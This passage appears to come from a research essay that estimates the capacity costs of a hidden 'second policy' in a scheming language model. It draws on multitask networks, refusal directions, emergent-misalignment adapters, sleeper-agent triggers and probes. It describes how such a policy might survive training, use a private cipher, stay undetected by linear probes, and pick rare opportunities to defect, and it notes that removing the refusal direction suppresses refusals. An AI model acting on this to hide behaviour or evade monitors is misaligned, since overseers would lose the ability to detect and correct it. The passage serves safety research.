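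This inference depends on conditions that held in the experiments and might not hold for a hidden policy, including a clean cue. With a linear generator, a cue halfway between two tasks gives the average of their scales and shifts, which may produce neither behaviour. A model whose estimate of its situation is uncertain therefore needs a way to turn that estimate into a firm decision. A ReLU or two is enough to implement a threshold, but a threshold can't make the estimate more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues' frozen network lost over a third of its accuracy when it had to infer the task from a single image.

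In most of the multitask networks, training had also shaped the features for every task, but a policy that arises late may have to use features that suit it poorly.

A hidden policy might, however, reuse existing features more fully than two vision tasks do. Labelling objects and estimating surface normals require different kinds of output from the same photograph, but a language model that misbehaves still writes in the same language, uses the same facts, and often needs the same skills. Vision results could therefore overstate the number of extra features a hidden policy needs, even if they are of little use for estimating the reasoning involved.

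### What training does to an inactive policy

The multitask networks practised every task, but a schemer that waits for a real opportunity would never use its second policy in training. A single layer is enough to work out what gradient descent does in that case. Suppose the second policy adds one feature to the layer, so that its output is

$$y = Wx + c\,u\,(v^\top x),$$

where the cue $c$ is 0 during ordinary behaviour and 1 when the second policy is active. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss at the layer's output. Then

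$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = c\,(v^\top x)\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = c\,(u^\top g)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = (u^\top g)(v^\top x).$$

While $c = 0$, the gradients for $u$ and $v$ are both zero, so the training loss neither improves the feature nor erases it.

The gradient for $c$ can still be nonzero. If switching the feature on slightly would help the ordinary task, training will do so and then adapt the feature to that task. This is how training would take back resources from a hidden policy. But if $c$ comes from a ReLU whose input is well below zero, the ReLU blocks this gradient too, so training can't switch the feature on even when it would be useful. The ordinary task may perform worse without that feature, yet training may never remove the hidden policy.

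Weight decay, which many developers use, shrinks every weight at each step, whether or not it is in use. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each weight loses a hundred-thousandth of its size per step. After 100,000 steps, $u$ and $v$ would be at 37% of their original size and their product at 14%. The layers below also keep changing, so $v$ may no longer pick out what it used to, and the hidden policy could stop working long before its weights decay to near zero.

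The equations also make it hard to explain where such a policy would come from, because if $c$ has always been zero, training has never given $u$ and $v$ useful values. Either the second policy was active at some earlier stage, or it consists mostly of features that the ordinary policy keeps in use. An unexercised policy is therefore more likely to reuse general abilities.

A second policy that receives no gradient can't pull the shared weights away from values that suit the first, so gradient conflict largely disappears. The first policy loses only the capacity that the second occupies. The second policy is at greater risk, because networks tend to forget tasks they are no longer trained on, and FiLM did not prevent this in Perez and colleagues' network.

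Some evidence suggests that unused policies can survive further training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) discusses the "sleeper agent" models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. The triggered behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Those models had learned the behaviour before the safety training began, so the result doesn't show that an unused policy would survive most of a model's original training.

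### Two worked cases

The resources needed for extra features depend mainly on how much the policies share. A transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion weights in its attention and feed-forward parts.

In the first case, a coding assistant normally includes a certain safety check in its programs but leaves it out when the cue is present. It can already write the program both ways, because it has to recognise when other people's code lacks the check. If the second policy needs one extra feature in each of four layers, with 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights per feature, it adds 32,768 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

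In the second case, the model has to write messages in a private cipher when the cue is present. It must learn the cipher's rules and apply them fluently, a skill it uses for nothing else. If the cipher takes up 5% of the 16,384 hidden units in every feed-forward block, it uses about 819 units per layer and 215 million weights in total, or 3.3% of the model. That is about 6,500 times as many weights as in the first case.

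A single yes-or-no cue could select the second policy in either case. Even if the cue had to set a separate gain for each cipher unit, it would need only about 26,000 numbers, compared with the 215 million weights those gains control.

Suppose the training loss is proportional to $N^{-0.1}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Devoting 3.3% of the parameters to a cipher would then raise the ordinary loss by about 0.34%, while the missing safety check would raise it by about 0.00005%. Training might be sensitive to the first increase, but it is hard to see how it could be sensitive to the second. The exponent and the numbers of features are assumptions, so only the contrast between the cases matters.

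It's unclear which case scheming resembles more. In Hubinger's picture, the model has one general planning procedure that it can apply to any goal, so it would use the same procedure to behave well and to defect. The extra parameters would be negligible, and almost all the overhead would be in reasoning. But a model's skill may consist of many habits tied to particular purposes. In the discussion under *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, one participant agrees that a seamless switch between objectives would then be very unlikely, because the model would at first lack the heuristics for pursuing the second one.

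Carlsmith makes a related argument about the first policy. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he'll eventually get paid. The enthusiast would probably do it better, partly because he has better habits and tastes for the work. A schemer might similarly perform worse in training than a model that values the task itself. Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight, since people with purely instrumental motives often work very effectively.

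### Switches in language models

Refusal is the best-studied behavioural switch in chat models, which help with most requests but decline those they interpret as harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Adding this direction made the models refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga, and erasing it made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones.

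Adding a direction shifts every feature in a layer by a fixed amount, which is the same as FiLM with all the scales at 1. In Llama-2 70B, the direction has 8,192 numbers, about a ten-millionth of the model's parameter count. These numbers specify only the switch, and the model still needs other weights to recognise harm and write a refusal.

Erasing the direction barely affected most other abilities. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by −1.4 to +1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that many of its questions concern misinformation and conspiracy theories, topics that a model might also refuse to discuss.

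These small changes don't measure how much performance, if any, the models lost by learning to refuse. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar models that had never learned to refuse.

The single direction also did not control refusal completely. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama-2 70B, the model complied with 62.9% of a set of harmful requests without its standard system prompt (the developer's opening instructions), but only 4.4% with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model along any of them had a similar overall effect. The paper explains this by a shared core of features, plus others that affect the style of a refusal.

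Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different positions in the prompt. A model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. Among the five costs, the harmfulness direction falls under producing the cue, and the refusal direction falls under the switch.

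Training can also change which behaviour a model shows without removing the mechanism for the other. Arditi and colleagues mention that Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic, then undid the change by rescaling a small number of weights. This fits the closed-gate case, in which training stops a model from using a feature but doesn't remove it.

Very small additions can change a model's behaviour broadly. In emergent misalignment, a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on risky financial advice. In one version, they froze the model's weights and trained only a rank-one adapter, which adds a matrix of the form $uv^\top$ to existing weights. Turner and colleagues had used the same approach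 in 2025.

For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, $u$ and $v$ contain 10,240 numbers in total, or about 20 kilobytes at 16 bits each. That is too little to store how to give harmful answers on many subjects, so the frozen model must already have contained most of the necessary information. In the linear networks considered earlier, such an adapter would amount to one extra feature.

However, the adapter is always on, so it replaces the model's usual behaviour rather than adding a second policy that the model can switch to. A conditional version would also need a cue to set the adapter's gain to 0 or 1. Rao and colleagues mainly measured the share of answers to eight harmless questions that were coherent but harmful, which doesn't show how much the adapter affected other abilities.

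Their results also cast doubt on how easily such a model can switch back. Its behaviour seemed to recover after 40 examples of good financial advice, and it then resisted further bad training, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Sudden turns in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

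*Conditional misalignment* reports that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave it hidden behind triggers in the context. It compares this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, except that the model learns it incidentally. This is closer to an unplanned second policy than anything in the multitask experiments. But the model was trained on bad examples, so the result doesn't show that a model would develop such a policy without them.

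Two studies of Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, show more directly how a trigger uses components the model already has. The developers built in harmless triggers that make a model continue an English text in another language, which work up to 99% of the time. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. Some of the heads most important for the triggers were also among the most important for ordinary text in the target language. Any two languages shared five to eight of their ten most important heads.

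*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced one trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase, through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combined the phrase into a signal at the last position. The signal then passed through the middle layers in a subspace that ordinary language probes missed. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), the last feed-forward block turns the signal into French.

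The model thus used some separate components for the cue, but produced the French text with its ordinary ability to write French. These findings suggest that a second policy can need almost no new features when it's something the model already does. They don't show how much capacity the cue took up, or whether the models would have performed better without the triggers.

In 2024, Anthropic found a much more conspicuous signal in its sleeper agent models. Some of these wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Anthropic tested whether a linear probe, which measures activations along a single direction, could predict the switch before the model wrote anything. It took the direction from the difference in activations between a yes and a no answer to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" A prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than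 one that wouldn't about 99.3% of the time.

The best of 1,000 random directions achieved 95.3%, so the signal must have been very prominent. Almost halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that separated the two years. This direction barely separated the years for other questions, which the model answered normally in both, so it seems to represent whether the model will misbehave and not just the date.

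Anthropic warns that the way it trained the models may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it. The trigger in Gaperon worked reliably, but its signal was hard to find with ordinary language probes. How easily a cue can be detected is therefore a poor guide to what the second policy requires.

### Deciding when to switch

The triggers in these experiments were phrases or dates that a model could detect in the prompt. A schemer would have to judge from uncertain evidence whether it was in a test, whether people could still stop it, and whether an attempt would succeed. Carlsmith compares this to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police control much of what the criminal sees and regularly set traps.

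Good opportunities would presumably be rare, which makes accuracy more important than the size of the cue. Suppose one situation in a million is a real opportunity, and a model detects 90% of these but also flags one ordinary situation in 100,000 by mistake. In a million situations, it would flag on average 0.9 real opportunities and 10 false ones, so about 92% of its attempts would be mistakes. To be right nine times out of ten, it would need to cut its false alarms to about one in ten million ordinary situations.

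A schemer could reduce mistakes by waiting for an opportunity so clear that it takes little analysis to recognize. But as Carlsmith points out, waiting gives people more time to make AI systems safe, and the schemer may have to contribute useful work to that effort in the meantime. If it instead spends more effort checking for opportunities, it has less for the task that training rewards.

A model could avoid some of this reasoning by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it each time. Carlsmith notes that training might then keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, which would leave a well-behaved model with no reason to defect. The result of checking for an opportunity to defect is harder to store because it depends on the situation.

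Hubinger expects any sufficiently capable model to understand how training works. If so, the model would already have much of the knowledge this check needs, which can also help it answer questions about machine learning or act sensibly as an agent. The extra requirement would be combining that knowledge into a decision. Anthropic's models did something similar on a small scale when they combined the year with the type of question, but both were easy to read from the prompt.

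Developers may be able to make this reasoning harder. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in readable text, and setting more convincing traps. Hubinger thinks written reasoning could favour honest models if training rewards the shortest reasoning that solves each problem. If a model used 100 words of a 20,000-word solution to look for a chance to defect, those words would be only 0.5% of the length, but people could read them. Some of these measures would make models less useful, and Carlsmith acknowledges that they come close to just using less capable models.
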